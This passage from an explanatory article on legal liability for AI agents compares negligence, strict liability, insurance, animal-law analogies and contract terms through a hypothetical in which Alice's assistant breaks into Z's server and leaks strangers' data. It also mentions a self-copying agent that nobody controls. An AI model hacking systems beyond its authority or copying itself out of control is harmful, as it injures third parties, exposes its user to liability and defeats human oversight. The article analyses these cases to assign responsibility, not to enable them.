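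That reply is convincing, but a more practical weakness is that the factors help a court decide whether the hack was intentional, not whether Alice, Company Y or the model developer should pay. Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility according to what each party controls, which would lead to the same disputes about evidence as in a negligence case. To make those disputes easier to resolve, they suggest that courts could draw conclusions against a defendant who controlled a system but can't explain what it did.

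### Dogs, foxes and wolves

A team at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center bases its model on medieval English animal law. The team sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*

| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is clearly accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian, such as a city's advice chatbot | Fox, such as an open model that thousands of people modify |
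| High risk | Pit bull, such as a system that prioritises emergency patients | Wolf, such as a self-copying agent that nobody controls |

Owners would be liable for agents classed as "dogs", with stricter rules for "pit bulls". The team would keep "wolves" away from anything dangerous. It also proposes digital "dog tags" that identify an agent's owner and permissions, and shared insurance or public funds to cover harm by agents that nobody can trace to a person.

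Gervais and Nay point out that AI systems differ from animals because companies design AI systems to pursue objectives. A rule that held only the owner liable could make Alice pay for a flaw in Company Y's design. The Harvard team can reply that its framework covers creators as well as owners and never required a single owner to bear all the liability.

The categories also assume that someone can judge an agent's risk beforehand. Alice's assistant would probably have been classified as low-risk until it broke into a server. Regulators could instead classify agents by what they can do with their access, but then almost any capable agent with a browser might count as high-risk.

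### The Singapore approach and strict liability

IMDA's working group didn't recommend a single rule. Most members thought the common law could handle many cases by placing more responsibility on those with more control and information. The weakness is that strangers harmed by an agent may get nothing if every company took reasonable care. Some members replied that unpredictable behaviour is itself foreseeable, so companies that release agents accept the risk. But treating every surprise as foreseeable would come close to strict liability without openly adopting it.

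Under strict liability, the claimants would not have to prove carelessness. One version would make a single company, perhaps Company Y, compensate them first, and it could then recover shares from other responsible parties. The claimants would be paid without having to find out whether the model's training or Company Y's safeguards failed.

A common objection is that a careful company would pay as much as a careless one and so would have no reason to test its agents. The Business Times argues this in its account of the class-booking case. But a careful company should cause fewer accidents and so pay less often. Suppose Company Y's agent has a 2% chance each year of causing €1 million in harm, and a €5,000 test would halve that chance. If Company Y has to pay for all the harm, the test saves it an expected

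1% × €1,000,000 = €10,000

so it has a good reason to run it. Under negligence, the reason is weaker if victims are unlikely to prove that the company skipped the test. Strict liability could make users less careful if they never had to pay, but a court could reduce the payment to a user who had misused the agent.

The risk of open-ended liability is more serious. An agent could leak data about millions of people, and fear of that liability might keep useful products off the market. The working group discussed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, capping the total amount, or covering only people within a certain number of steps of the agent. A one-step limit might cover Z but exclude the strangers, who have less power to protect themselves. A cap seems fairer, although everyone might then recover only part of their loss.

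### Compulsory insurance

Strict liability gives a company less reason to be careful if it can't pay for the harm it causes. If Company Y owned only €300,000, it could lose no more than that. The same €5,000 test would reduce its expected loss by only 1% × €300,000 = €3,000, so it might skip the test, and if the harm occurred, the victims would go uncompensated for most of their €1 million loss. Compulsory insurance could protect the victims, and it could restore the incentive to test if the insurer charged more for an untested agent.

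Gervais and Nay's proposals include mandatory insurance and pooled compensation funds. The panel that Keith describes considered the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on insurance and liability for nuclear accidents, as a model. Participants objected that AI risks are hard to price because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share a weakness.

Shared weaknesses can make the losses much harder to insure. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a €100,000 claim in a year. The expected total is €1 million, and if the accidents are independent, the actual total will rarely exceed €2 million. Now suppose all the companies use one model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a flaw in it causes a claim at every company. The expected total is still €1 million, but if the flaw does cause those claims, they will total €100 million, which could ruin the insurer.

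Nuclear accident insurance offers a partial solution. Each reactor operator buys a first layer of insurance, and if an accident's damages exceed it, all operators contribute to a second layer, up to a limit. AI companies could do the same, so the insurer wouldn't have to predict and fund the whole loss alone. The pool would still need limits and perhaps a government guarantee, since companies that depend on the same faulty model might all face large losses at once.

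### What provider contracts can shift

AI providers use contracts to pass losses to their customers. Dickinson Wright describes updated commercial terms from a major provider that make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A provider can also cap what it will pay or require an indemnity, which is a customer's promise to reimburse it for claims by others. Customers with enough bargaining power can ask the provider to indemnify them, for example against an agent's unauthorised acts.

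These terms don't bind Z or the strangers, because a contract generally binds only those who made it. If a court orders Company Y to pay the strangers €60,000, it must pay even though Alice agreed to take responsibility. Company Y might then try to recover the money from her, but consumer law may stop it from enforcing such a term. A business customer usually has less protection.

The same principle prevents the strangers from enforcing any safety promise that Company Y made to Alice. A disclaimer might also affect them indirectly. IMDA's working group thought a disclaimer could help show that Company Y had taken care, or could limit its duty of care. Many members worried that every company would disclaim everything, leaving the user with all the risk. A court should give little weight to a general warning about unexpected actions, especially when it comes from the company that controls the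 design and the person harmed never saw it.

### Who pays for the midnight hack

| Rule | Who would probably pay Z and the strangers | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Company Y or the model developer, or nobody | Whether the claimants can prove a duty, a missing safeguard and foreseeable harm |
| Vicarious liability | Probably nobody; perhaps an employer if the agent had worked for a business | Whether a court extends the rule to software |
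| US product liability | Company Y or the model developer, if anyone | Whether the software counts as a defective product and the law covers financial loss |
| Revised EU directive | Nobody for these losses | Z is a company, and theft after a leak is financial loss |
| AB 316 | The same party as under the underlying claim | Company Y loses one defence |
| *Mobley* | Nobody | The case concerns employment discrimination |
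| Hawley–Murphy bill | A developer without reasonable safeguards; perhaps a reckless user | The final wording, if it becomes law |
| Five factors | Probably Company Y, perhaps with the model developer | Who controlled the relevant design choices |
| Owned animals | Probably Company Y; Alice's share is unclear | Who counts as the agent's owner |
| Singapore's control-based approach | Company Y or the model developer if careless; otherwise unsettled | Who could have prevented the hack |
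| Strict liability | Company Y first, if the law names it | The law's limits on amount and type of loss |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer or a shared pool, once someone is liable | The policy's cap and exclusions |

If existing law gives the strangers no good claim against the companies behind the agent, they may try to claim against Z, which held their documents, under their contracts with Z or data protection law. But Z had taken industry-standard security measures and could use that in its defence, so the strangers might recover nothing from Z either.
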